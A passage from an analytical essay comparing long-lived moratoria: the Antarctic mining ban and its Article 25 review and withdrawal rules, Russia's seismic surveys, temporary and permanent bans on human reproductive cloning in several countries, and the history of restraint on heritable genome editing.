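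The negotiators had given claimants a veto to avoid conflict over sovereignty. Years earlier they had agreed that any mining rules must be acceptable both to states with claims and to states that rejected those claims. Opponents of mining then used the veto to block mining altogether, which it was not designed to do. If the convention had needed ratification by any 16 of the 20 states, Antarctica might have had a working mining regime by the early 1990s even without Australia and France.

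### How the restraint became a ban

When they adopted the convention, the parties had also extended the restraint, with every state at the meeting agreeing to urge people to refrain from mineral activities pending the convention's "timely entry into force". This was broader than the 1977 text because the convention counted prospecting as a mineral activity. After the two refusals, the restraint was still tied to the convention's entry into force, which was no longer going to happen.

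A government keen on mining could instead have argued that restraint made sense only while rules were on the way, and that the word "timely" implied nobody had promised to wait forever. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but acting on it would have meant mining without any agreed right to the minerals, in territory that another state might claim, and against strong public opposition. Herzog and Parson report that firms had been reluctant to invest in Antarctica without a legal regime, so the collapse of the regime made mining less attractive, and it removed no legal barrier.

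The collapse also meant that supporters of mining had to negotiate a second convention and win over the states that had just rejected the first. Supporters of a ban needed agreement too, but Antarctica had no mines to close, so they were asking governments to make the existing situation binding. They still did not get agreement easily. In the United States, Congress barred American firms from Antarctic mineral activity in 1990 and endorsed a permanent ban, while the executive branch pressed other governments to keep future mining possible.

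Tracey, in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, calls the result a rapid change in thinking. The parties adopted the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991, a little over three years after they had adopted rules for mining. It entered into force more than six years later, on 14 January 1998. Both dates appear in the University of Oslo's copy of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991). Every state that was a Consultative Party when the protocol was adopted had to ratify it first. If one of them had refused, the ban could have failed in the same way as the mining convention.

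### What Articles 7 and 25 require

The ban is one sentence in Article 7, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991): "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." It has no date or condition. Article 24 forbids reservations, so no state could join the Protocol while exempting itself from the ban, the way Norway exempted itself from the whaling moratorium by objecting to it.

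The ban on Antarctic mining has no time limit, as the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* states, but people often say that it expires in 2048. Tracey, who worked at the Division, wrote to correct this kind of misunderstanding. The year comes from Article 25, under which a second way of amending the Protocol becomes available in 2048.

The first way has been open since 1998. Article 25(1) lets the parties amend the Protocol "at any time" through the Antarctic Treaty's procedure, which requires the Consultative Parties to agree unanimously. The explanatory notes to the United Kingdom's *Antarctic Act 2013* describe this as the only route until 2048. It remains available after that, so the Consultative Parties could still use it in 2060 if they all wanted mining.

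The second way becomes available in January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force. Under Article 25(2), any Consultative Party may then request a conference to review how the Protocol is working, and the parties must hold one as soon as practicable. If no party requests one, the ban continues.

Under Article 25(3), adopting an amendment at such a conference takes a majority of all parties to the Protocol, including three quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. At least 20 of those 26 must vote in favour, so seven can block an amendment by withholding their votes. ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol* gives the first requirement as a majority of the Consultative Parties, which is a smaller group than the treaty specifies. Herzog and Parson write that a majority may adopt the old minerals convention or negotiate a new regime, but they omit the three-quarters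 requirement.

Once adopted, the amendment enters into force under Article 25(4) only when three quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991. Three quarters of today's 29 parties is 22, but the amendment needs at least 26 ratifications because any one of the original states can block it by refusing to ratify.

Article 25(5)(a) adds a rule specific to mining, under which the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mineral activities is in force. The regime must include an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must protect the interests of states on both sides of the dispute over territorial claims. Any proposal at a review conference to change Article 7 must include such a regime. Delegates would therefore have to complete negotiations like those of 1982 to 1988 before they could lift the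 ban.

Under this requirement, a deadlock over the rules keeps the Antarctic mining ban in place, whereas in many moratoria a deadlock can benefit people who want the activity to resume, because the halt eventually lapses. The parties could remove the requirement by unanimous agreement, but if they all agreed on mining, they would have little need to remove it.

Herzog and Parson's label for the result, a "fifty-year moratorium", wrongly suggests that the default changes in 2048.

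### The walk-out clause

Article 25(5)(b) contains the exit clause that the United States insisted on. If an amendment on mining has not entered into force within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice that it is withdrawing from the Protocol, and the withdrawal takes effect two years after that notice. The Protocol contains no other right to withdraw.

Herzog and Parson describe the trigger as an amendment that a state has *proposed*, and they conclude that a state could escape the ban by proposing a mining regime and waiting. But the treaty requires "adoption", so a government that wants to leave must win over a majority of the parties and at least 20 of the original 26 before the waiting period begins.

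Suppose that a conference in 2048 adopts an amendment to allow a mining regime, with 22 of the 26 voting for it and four against. If the four then refuse to ratify, the amendment never takes effect and Article 7 stays as it is. But from 2051 any party to the Protocol may give notice of withdrawal, and the first could be out by 2053. If the states that want to mine leave, the ban will remain in force but no longer bind them. To avoid this, the four might prefer to ratify a strict mining regime.

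So the clause weakens the individual veto. In 1989 Australia and France could refuse to ratify the minerals convention, and the other governments had no remedy under the treaty. After 2048 a single state's refusal to ratify an amendment would let the others leave, so opponents of mining would be safer gathering seven votes to defeat the amendment before adoption. Seven is still a fairly small group, and it is also the number of states with territorial claims, all of which are among the 26.

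Leaving would not solve a mining company's problems either. The departing state would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, which freezes territorial claims, and no other government would have recognised its right to the minerals. Herzog and Parson think the withdrawal clause may have made the ban more durable, because a stricter ban might not survive the pressure to mine after a valuable discovery. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has announced such a discovery.

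### Rules, or a lack of profit?

A sceptic could say that the rules have done very little. Nobody has mined Antarctica under the Protocol, but nobody mined it between 1977 and 1998 either, when the only limit for most of the world was voluntary restraint. Ice covers nearly all of the land, the seas are dangerous and the distances are enormous. If mining there would lose money, countries give up no profit by keeping a ban, and its survival doesn't show how well it was drafted.

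The evidence on resources is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. Herzog and Parson describe the continent's mineral potential as largely unexplored, though preliminary research suggests there may be fossil fuels and precious metals. The largest figure in circulation comes from Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral exploration company, which claimed in February 2020 that basins off East Antarctica held a potential 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet that has investigated the surveys for years, puts that at about 500 billion barrels. This is an estimate of what the rocks might contain, not a measured reserve, and it doesn't show how much anyone could extract or what a barrel would cost.

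Better figures are unlikely to appear while the ban lasts. A company normally has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a deposit is worth developing, and Article 7 forbids drilling for that purpose. The ban therefore keeps people from learning how much it costs them. This probably helps the ban last, since an abundant but unproven resource creates less pressure to lift it than a known one would. Whaling governments, by contrast, could point to scientists' counts of minke whales.

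The economic and legal explanations for the absence of Antarctic mining also overlap. Mining there is unprofitable partly because no company can obtain a secure right to what it finds. The reluctance of firms in the 1970s suggests that legal uncertainty was a deterrent even before any binding ban, and a treaty that provides no permits maintains that uncertainty. The lack of profit therefore shouldn't be counted entirely as evidence that the rules aren't what prevents mining.

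The ban looks largely untested. It has faced only modest commercial interest and no existing industry trying to resume work, which makes it an easier case than whaling. Treaty parties have reaffirmed it several times, including in 2016. More than 50 countries renewed their pledge to keep Antarctica free of mining on the treaty's sixtieth anniversary, according to SBS's *Australia re-commits to keeping Antarctic free of mining, military*, and Daily Maverick reports that the US State Department led another reaffirmation in Helsinki in June 2023. These declarations show that governments want the ban to continue under current conditions, but none of them had to give up a known oilfield to sign.

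### Russia's seismic surveys

Russia's behaviour is the best evidence that at least one government values the option to mine. Its survey ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, has sailed to Antarctica via Cape Town in most years since the ban took effect, according to Daily Maverick. The crew carries out seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map the rock beneath the seabed.

Other countries have done similar work for decades, but S&P Global (2020) reported that Rosgeo differed in February 2020 by openly connecting its surveys with oil and gas. Rosgeo has since argued that the surveys are legal science. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that it repeated this in May 2024, a day after Chilean officials spoke out. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, had promised to firmly oppose any attempt to extract minerals or hydrocarbons.

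The dispute is difficult to settle because Article 7 bans mineral activity but permits scientific research. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, points out that the Protocol defines neither term. The minerals convention had defined prospecting to include geophysical investigations aimed at finding areas with mineral potential, but it is hard to tell the purpose of an investigation from a ship's track. The parties had noticed the problem in the 1970s. The treaty handbook acknowledges that some geological research uses methods "virtually indistinguishable from those used in prospecting", and says the difference is that researchers must give notice in advance and make their observations freely available.

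By that standard, a survey looks less like science if its operators hide it. Russia told the treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 that it had carried out marine geophysical work during its 2024–25 season. Daily Maverick (2026) compared this report with the survey ship's broadcast positions. They placed the ship in the Baltic while it was surveying about 18,500 kilometres away, off the part of Antarctica that no state claims, and the outlet concluded that they had apparently been faked. Even if they were, that alone doesn't show that the ship was prospecting, because the crew may have been evading sanctions that the United States imposed on the vessel in February 2024.

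A Russian document from 2025 gives more direct evidence of motive. It sets out the accusations against a Ukrainian scientist whom Russia had arrested, and in it officials object to proposed marine protected areas because Russia would lose "the opportunity to develop hydrocarbon resources" (Gibson, 2025, *Russia's interest in Antarctic oil exposed after Ukrainian scientist's arrest*). They wrote it for a criminal case, not as a statement of Antarctic policy, but it suggests that some of them regard future extraction as a real possibility. The Russian delegation to the 2025 treaty meeting also included Pavel Lunev, who until 2023 ran the state firm that maps Antarctica's oil, gas and other minerals, according to Daily Maverick's *Putin's oil and gas man joins secretive Antarctic Treaty meeting in Milan* (2025).

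Other governments have mostly responded with statements. S&P Global reported that in May 2024 the British and Russian governments played down the fears, and that Russia stressed the voyages were scientific. A British parliamentary inquiry later found that the nature and intent of the surveys "cast doubt on compliance" with the ban (quoted in Daily Maverick, 2025). In October 2025 the Foreign Office said it had accepted most of the inquiry's 99 recommendations and would include action against mining in Britain's first Antarctic strategy (separate Daily Maverick report, 2025).

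A party that suspects a breach of Article 7 has a stronger response available under Articles 18 to 20 of the Protocol. It can demand consultations and, if the two sides have not agreed on a way to settle the dispute within twelve months, take the case to arbitration or, where both have accepted its jurisdiction, the International Court of Justice. No party appears to have used this procedure against Russia. Governments may doubt that they could prove prospecting, or fear that a tribunal would interpret "scientific research" broadly and legitimise the surveys.

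Russia's defence is some evidence that the rules matter. Its officials have publicly given assurances that they are not prospecting, when they could have claimed a right to do so. A government that describes its surveys as science cannot easily move on to drilling for oil, which would be much harder to describe that way. But a government that thought drilling unprofitable for now would also collect data and keep its options open until 2048 or later.

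The Hiroshima meeting adopted a resolution calling on governments to make better use of their shared system for reporting Antarctic activities, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The parties also welcomed a report on US inspections carried out in January 2026. Both measures could make it harder to disguise prospecting. Adnkronos' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reported that China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins that an overwhelming majority supported. Until 2048, the unanimity rule that let them do so also lets any Consultative Party block an amendment to permit mining, and it lets Russia block a stricter definition of scientific research.

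## Human reproductive cloning and time limits that ran out

The Antarctic ban stays in force if governments do nothing. After scientists cloned a sheep in the 1990s, several legislatures took the opposite approach and passed bans on human cloning that would expire within a few years unless renewed. Legislators kept renewing the bans on cloning to create a child or made them permanent, sometimes after letting them lapse. Any rules they loosened were on embryo research. The bans on cloning to create a child lasted even though end dates seem like good protection against permanence, since nobody has to win a vote to lift a ban that expires.

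### One technique with two uses

To clone an animal, a scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all its DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. A pulse of electricity starts the egg dividing, and the embryo has almost the same DNA as the donor. Biologists call this somatic cell nuclear transfer. A team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used it to make Dolly, a lamb cloned from an adult ewe's udder cell, and announced the result in February 1997. That June, the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission explained in *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) that the result was surprising because it showed that an egg could "reprogram" the nucleus of an adult cell.

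In reproductive cloning, a doctor would put a cloned human embryo into a womb so that a child could be born. In research cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for several days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys the embryo. They hope to turn these cells into tissue that matches a patient.

Almost everyone in the political debate opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning. People who give an embryo the moral standing of a child saw research cloning as creating human life in order to destroy it, while many scientists and patients saw it as a possible source of treatments. Both uses begin with making a cloned embryo, so legislators had to decide whether to forbid that step or only putting the embryo into a womb.

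### The five-year ban that Congress never passed

Ten days after the announcement of Dolly, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers to hold off voluntarily. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association, agreed at once, and several scientific societies later adopted five-year moratoria. Clinton also gave a new 18-member commission ninety days to report on the law and ethics of cloning.

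Herzog and Parson recount that the members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission had trouble agreeing on the ethics and relied mainly on the danger to the child. They concluded that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable "at this time", as The Spokesman-Review reported in *3- To 5-Year Ban Urged On Cloning Of Humans*. The commission recommended a federal ban with a sunset clause, an end date written into the law, so that Congress would have to decide after three to five years whether the country still needed the ban.

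Clinton proposed a five-year ban. Under a draft in the papers of the White House's Domestic Policy Council, the commission would have reported within four and a half years on the science, the ethics and whether to continue the ban. Congress might have had only six months to act on its advice before the ban expired.

Critics attacked the commission's reliance on safety. Pat Mooney of RAFI, the campaign group that became the ETC Group, complained that it had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety for mother and embryo. Baptist Press reported that private clinics could still clone embryos under the plan, as long as nobody used them to make babies. Mooney had a point, because a ban that rests on safety loses its justification once someone finds a safe method. But safety was the objection the members could agree on, and a temporary ban made sense because the safety problem might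 be temporary.

In 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced a plan to clone people before Congress could forbid it. The Food and Drug Administration responded that any attempt without its approval would be illegal. Senators then introduced a bill, S. 1601, that would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by nuclear transfer. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against it, arguing that the agency's authority and the voluntary moratoria gave enough protection. Opponents filibustered the bill, and the Senate voted 54 to 42 against ending the debate.

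The House of Representatives passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate voted on neither. A rival 2003 Senate bill to ban only reproductive cloning also failed. Both camps wanted to outlaw cloning a child, but neither would accept the other's position on whether the same law should ban research cloning.

President George W. Bush's bioethics council split similarly in 2002. All its members opposed cloning to produce children. Ten also wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning, though some of them would have preferred a permanent ban. Seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. Baptist Press reported that the law professor Stephen Carter signed neither recommendation.

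If Congress had passed Clinton's bill in 1997, the ban would have come up for renewal in about 2002, during this deadlock. Either camp could have held up the renewal to get its way on research, so the ban might have lapsed even though hardly anyone in Congress wanted to allow reproductive cloning. A plain extension might also have passed easily. But an end date exposes a popular ban to disputes about other issues, a risk the commission's plan did not address.

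The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a child. It relies on the funding ban, state laws and the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority, which nobody had challenged when Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016. At the federal level this is close to a de facto moratorium.

### California and Australia

In 1997, California's legislature passed a five-year moratorium on cloning a human being, which took effect in January 1998, and told the state health department to appoint expert advisers. In their January 2002 report, *Cloning Californians?*, the advisers recommended that the state ban reproductive cloning and allow research cloning under regulation. Legislators followed the advice that year. Before the moratorium expired, they replaced it with a permanent ban, and they passed a separate law that expressly permitted stem cell research, including research that uses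 nuclear transfer.

The temporary ban on reproductive cloning became permanent, and scientists gained more legal security than before. They also had strong public support. In 2004, Californian voters approved three billion dollars in bonds for stem cell research.

Australia's Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002 was stricter, because it banned making a cloned embryo for any purpose. It had no end date but required an independent review after two years. A committee under John Lockhart, a former judge, reported in December 2005. It recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning and letting scientists create cloned embryos under licence, as long as nobody implanted one or let it develop for more than 14 days.

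The Australian government at first declined to change the law. Kay Patterson, a former health minister, then introduced a bill based on the review, and the party leaders let members vote according to conscience. The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 32 and the House of Representatives by 82 to 62 in late 2006. Parliament also renamed the 2002 act to refer to "human cloning for reproduction". Another review in 2011 recommended keeping both the ban and the licences.

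A required review is weaker than an end date. If Patterson had not taken up the report, the full ban would have continued, because ministers did not have to put the recommendations to a vote. But the review gave supporters of research cloning an official report to campaign with, and it separated the part of the ban they opposed from the part almost everyone supported.

Australia also tried a true sunset clause in a companion law on embryo research. The law limited destructive research to surplus fertility-clinic embryos created before 5 April 2002. The restriction expired on schedule three years later, and Parliament didn't renew it. Researchers who wanted newer embryos could then get them without winning another vote.

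### Israel's repeated renewals

Israel has used end dates for longer than any other country discussed here. Hagai Merom, a member of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, proposed a ban after reports about Dolly and rumours of experiments on people. The Knesset passed it unanimously on 29 December 1998, according to BioWorld. The law forbade cloning a person and, in a separate clause, creating one from permanently altered eggs or sperm. Its stated purpose, reprinted in GLPHR's *Middle East*, a collection of national laws, was to set a five-year period for examining the moral, legal, social and scientific questions.

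| Year of law | End date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | January 2004 | First ban, for five years |
| 2004 | 2009 | Purpose rewritten |
| 2009 | May 2016 | Longer term of seven years |
| 2016 | 23 May 2020 | Ban covers any method of cloning |
| 2020 | 29 May 2024 | Renewal |
| 2024 | 31 May 2029, as the government proposed | Clause on altered eggs and sperm extended to other cells |

The Knesset nearly abandoned the time limit at the first renewal. Its science committee voted in 2004 to make the ban permanent, against the advice of the government and experts. The committee's chair said there was "no need to be a professor of bioethics" to take a position against cloning. Hayadan's *Ban on cloning for five years* (2004) reported that the health and science ministers moved to restore the five-year term, and they succeeded. But legislators also rewrote the purpose clause. The law had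 been passed to allow time for study, whereas the aim in the later text, State of Israel's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999), is "to prevent reproductive cloning in humans".

Scientists were the main defenders of that date. In 2009 they persuaded legislators that a permanent law would deter some researchers from starting any cloning work, even with no reproductive aim, because they might later be forbidden to finish it. Siegel-Itzkovich reported in The Jerusalem Post that the government asked for five more years and the committee chose seven. The committee's chairman, Meir Sheetrit, said that cloning to make "new people" would be wrong even if it became safe, but also that the extension showed the Knesset would reconsider. These statements are consistent only if he meant that it would reconsider research. BioEdge's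 *Israeli Knesset extends moratorium on human cloning* reported that the Knesset had once again declined to ban reproductive cloning, which is misleading because the extension kept it a crime for seven more years.

The law lapsed before its 2004 renewal and again before its 2009 renewal. In July 2024, the manager of Israel's national committee on human experiments told legislators that the committee now discusses each extension a year early to prevent another gap. She said she did not expect anyone to start cloning if the law lapsed. The minutes, Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 38 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2024), also record that the Knesset amended the law in May 2024 and now formally labels it a temporary provision.

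Later renewals made the ban broader. *Clone wars* (Harkov, 2016) reports that in 2016 legislators extended the ban to every possible and future method because they worried that someone could get around it with a technique the original law had not mentioned. The final vote was 31 to 2, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*. In 2024 legislators extended the clause on altered eggs and sperm to other cells, because scientists might one day create a person without using either.

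At the July 2024 meeting, members also discussed a model of an early human embryo that scientists at the Weizmann Institute had grown from stem cells. The chairman of the national committee said that the work had complied with the law and that the model could not have survived. The Knesset committee's legal adviser thought that the recent amendment forbade such work without special permission. This reading seems too broad, since the amendment covers altered cells used to create a person, but it shows that a review can create legal doubt about new research as well as allow it.

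Knesset's *הצעת חוק איסור התערבות גנטית (שיבוט אדם ושינוי גנטי בתאי רבייה)* (2024), the bill behind the latest extension, gives the government's reasons for keeping the time limit. The government argued that a method suitable for treatment or research might appear within four or five years, and that having to debate the law again and actively decide on it had kept the subject under regular review. It also acknowledged that there had been no breakthrough in cloning a whole person. After 25 years, these reviews had changed the law's wording several times but had not brought it closer to allowing reproductive cloning.

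The Center for Public Integrity cites a UNESCO finding that Italy and Russia were the only other countries to try a temporary ban. Italy replaced its ministerial orders with a permanent ban in 2004. Russia's five-year ban of 2002 expired in 2007, and legislators restored it in 2010 without a new expiry date. It now lasts until a federal law sets out how people may use cloning technology on humans, a condition similar to the one in the Antarctic mining ban.

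### Who was organised when the time ran out

When a ban has an end date, legislators must either renew it or let it lapse. The outcome depends on who is organised at the time, and hardly anyone was campaigning to clone a child. Some infertile couples or bereaved parents might have wanted to, but they formed no lobby comparable to the universities, biotechnology companies and patient groups behind stem cell research. The few who did speak up for reproductive cloning probably harmed their cause. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby, but it never produced evidence.

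Supporters of research cloning, by contrast, got something in all three places. Australia legalised their work, California protected it, and Israel kept a time limit that reassured them. Legislators could grant this and still forbid reproductive cloning, which the researchers had no interest in defending. Narrowing the ban to reproductive cloning probably made it more durable, because its best-organised opponents no longer had a reason to fight it.

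A fixed term could easily have ended the whaling moratorium, because its supporters often fell short of three quarters of the votes. With a vote of 31 to 2, it matters much less whether supporters have to win a vote to extend a ban or opponents have to win one to lift it.

Legislators may instead have renewed the bans because they found the arguments against cloning convincing, whoever was lobbying them. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which a strong group demanded the right to clone children and legislators still refused, and there hasn't been one. The lapses in Israel and Russia are also weak evidence about demand, because nobody could reliably clone a person at the time.

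### A European protocol and a failed world treaty

From the start, European governments chose a ban with no end date. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a protocol on cloning for signature on 12 January 1998, less than a year after Dolly was announced. The protocol forbids any intervention that seeks to "create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead, and allows no exceptions. It took effect in March 2001 for the states that had ratified it.

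The drafters left each state to define "human being", which let governments that disagreed about embryos accept the same text. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean only a person who has been born. The protocol's parent convention separately forbids creating embryos for research. Britain and Germany signed neither the protocol nor the convention.

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning. They wanted to start where governments agreed and address research cloning later. Costa Rica, supported by the United States and many other countries, wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Supporters of the broader treaty feared that a narrower one would imply approval of research cloning. Britain and other countries that allowed such research would not join a treaty that condemned it. In November 2003, a committee of the General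 Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

Governments then gave up on a treaty and negotiated a non-binding declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments that oppose research cloning can read this as saying that all human cloning violates dignity, while those that support it can read it as covering only the cloning that does. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license research cloning.

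The dispute ended as it had in Congress. The governments all opposed cloning a child, but they could not agree on a treaty banning it because each side tied the ban to its position on research. Unlike the Antarctic ban, this treaty did not yet exist, so the deadlock left the world without a binding rule.

National laws still differ on cloning for research. According to Pincock's *Singapore rules on cloning*, Singapore's parliament banned reproductive cloning in 2004 but left scientists free to use nuclear transfer to develop stem cells. Ireland's *Health (Assisted Human Reproduction) Act 2024* (Irish Statute Book) prohibits stem cell research that involves creating or using a cloned human embryo. The Israeli government counted more than 30 countries that ban reproductive cloning and about 15 that allow research cloning.

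### Which objections survived the progress in animals

Safety was the objection most likely to weaken as scientists learned more. The Roslin team had needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb, Dolly. Many early clones of other animals died in the womb or soon after birth, and Dolly's arthritis and death at six led people to suspect that clones aged too fast. In 2016, researchers at the University of Nottingham reported that 13 cloned sheep aged seven to nine, four of them from Dolly's cell line, were healthy for their age apart from some mostly mild arthritis.

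Results in monkeys are less reassuring. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had transferred 79 embryos made from foetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy infants were born. They also transferred embryos made from adult cells into 42 surrogates, and two infants were born but died soon afterwards. The second result matters more for human cloning, because a person who wanted a clone would normally supply adult cells. In 2024 Chinese scientists reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. To make it, they had replaced the part of the embryo that forms the placenta.

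The fear of rapid ageing has therefore weakened, but cloning still fails far too often for anyone to try it responsibly in people. Bush's bioethics council added that the experiments needed to make it safe would be unethical, because the first subjects would be children. This argument is strong while failures are common but weaker as a permanent objection, since doctors also could not prove in advance that in vitro fertilisation was safe for children, and most people now accept it.

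Another objection was that a clone would lack an identity of its own. The crude version of this objection, that a clone is a copy of a person, was always weak, because identical twins share their DNA and are plainly different people. Animal cloning has weakened it further. The first cloned cat, born in 2001, had a different coat from its donor.

A better version concerns other people's expectations. A child cloned from a gifted pianist, or from a dead sibling, might grow up being constantly compared with that person. Experiments on sheep and monkeys cannot test this. The harm would come largely from parents who believe that genes determine more than they do, and such parents can burden an ordinary child too. Still, someone who chooses to clone a particular person is probably more likely than most to hold that belief, so the worry has some merit.

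The council contrasted procreation with manufacture, arguing that parents ought to accept whatever child they have rather than order one to a known design. Better cloning techniques would not answer this objection, and might make it more pressing, since a reliable service would be easier to sell. Companies already sell pet owners clones of their dead pets.

Defenders of reproductive cloning can reply that an infertile couple might use it simply to have a genetically related child and then love that child unconditionally, and that the objection would also count against choosing among embryos, which many countries allow. These replies show that cloning need not involve treating a child as a product, but they do not persuade people who think that choosing a child's whole genome is wrong whatever the parents' motives. Sheetrit took a position of this kind in 2009, which no result from animal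 research could have changed.

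## Heritable genome editing and conditions with no agreed test

Several of the cloning bans had end dates. For heritable genome editing, scientists and governments have usually agreed instead that nobody should attempt it yet, or until certain conditions are met. American advisers first took this position in 1985. Nobody has settled how to tell when the conditions are met, and the restraint has lasted in some form for more than forty years.

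### Editing a patient and editing a descendant

Genome editing changes the DNA of a living cell at a chosen place. It became much easier after 2012, when biologists described CRISPR, a tool they had adapted from the defences of bacteria. Doctors mostly use it on somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. For example, they can edit a patient's blood stem cells to treat sickle-cell disease, and the patient's children won't inherit the change.

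Heritable editing, also called germline editing, alters an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo that a clinic then uses to start a pregnancy. If it works as intended, every cell of the child carries the change, and the child can pass it on.

The usual aim of heritable genome editing is to spare a child a serious genetic disease. Most couples at risk can already do that by having their embryos tested and choosing an unaffected one. Testing doesn't help when both parents have the same recessive disease, because every embryo inherits it. Such couples are rare, but somatic editing could make them more common. Patients who survive because of it can still pass on their mutations, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* noted in July 2026.

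### "At present"

In the early 1980s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, assigned its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to review the first proposals to treat patients by giving them new genes. The committee had grown out of the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing. On 1 April 1985 its working group still had no position on germline changes, so three members drafted one over lunch, as Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi recount in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2021). A month later the committee approved text under which it would not "at present" entertain proposals for germline alterations but would consider treatments of somatic cells.

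The group set germline work aside for a political reason, hoping to protect ordinary gene therapy from opposition to germline engineering. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin had published a letter against germline engineering signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians, and a senator had put it in the Congressional Record. But the group did not want to rule out germline work forever. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, asked for an outright ban that year, and Cook-Deegan reports that the working group chose to keep its own wording.

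On paper, this restraint was weak. It covered researchers with NIH funding, it never became a federal regulation, and the committee could have dropped it by announcing a change of policy. It had no stated condition for ending. Yet it lasted 34 years with only minor changes, probably because hardly anyone challenged it. The available techniques were too crude to use on an embryo. The closest thing to a challenge was a 1995 proposal to help women with diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that have their own genes and pass from mother to child. Doctors would have moved the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg. But the procedure involved no recombinant DNA, so the committee had no duty to review it.

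In April 2015 the director of NIH, Francis Collins, quoted the sentence, which concerned only the proposals one committee would read, as one of three arguments against editing the genes of human embryos. Four years later NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-transfer proposals, and the sentence lapsed with that role, although nobody had decided that germline changes were now acceptable.

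### Article 13 and the summit conditions

European governments prohibited heritable genome editing in Article 13 of the 1997 Oviedo Convention, the parent treaty of the European cloning protocol. The article allows people to modify a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if their aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the article binds 30 states. It has no end date, but the treaty provides for re-examination.

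A Council of Europe committee began such a re-examination in November 2020. In June 2021 it decided that "the conditions were not met" for changing the article, according to the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*. But Article 13 contains no conditions for its own removal, and the conclusions list none, referring only to the state of the science and the ethical issues. The committee then clarified that researchers may edit embryos with approval, but nobody may use those embryos to have a child.

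The best-known conditions come from a summit that the American, British and Chinese science academies held in Washington in December 2015. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's twelve organisers concluded that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also asked for regulatory oversight and regular review of the question.

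At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The organisers called the work irresponsible and criticised its weak medical justification, poor design and secrecy. A Chinese court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

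In the same statement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Their new criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and attention to effects on society. They dropped the condition of broad consensus and wrote only that public acceptability would probably vary between jurisdictions.

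*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) reports that the German Ethics Council had already noticed a similar shift. Statements went from treating heritable editing as impermissible while its risks were unknown to treating it as permissible if someone worked the risks out. The two positions are logically close, but the later one sounds much more like an intention to go ahead.

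### The moratorium that never started

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*). They included Eric Lander, a geneticist who had helped organise the 2015 summit, Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, and Paul Berg, who had led the committee behind the 1974 moratorium.

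"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" asked governments to pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, and suggested five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, evaluated the case openly, and established that there was broad national consensus (Medical Xpress, 2019). The paper explicitly stated that it was not proposing a permanent ban.

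Critics included Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, who had sat on the 2015 committee with Lander. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quoted one objection, that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. That is probably true, since Chinese guidelines already prohibited the work. The objection is weaker in general, because a formal rule can still deter clinics, investors and colleagues whose help a less secretive researcher would need.

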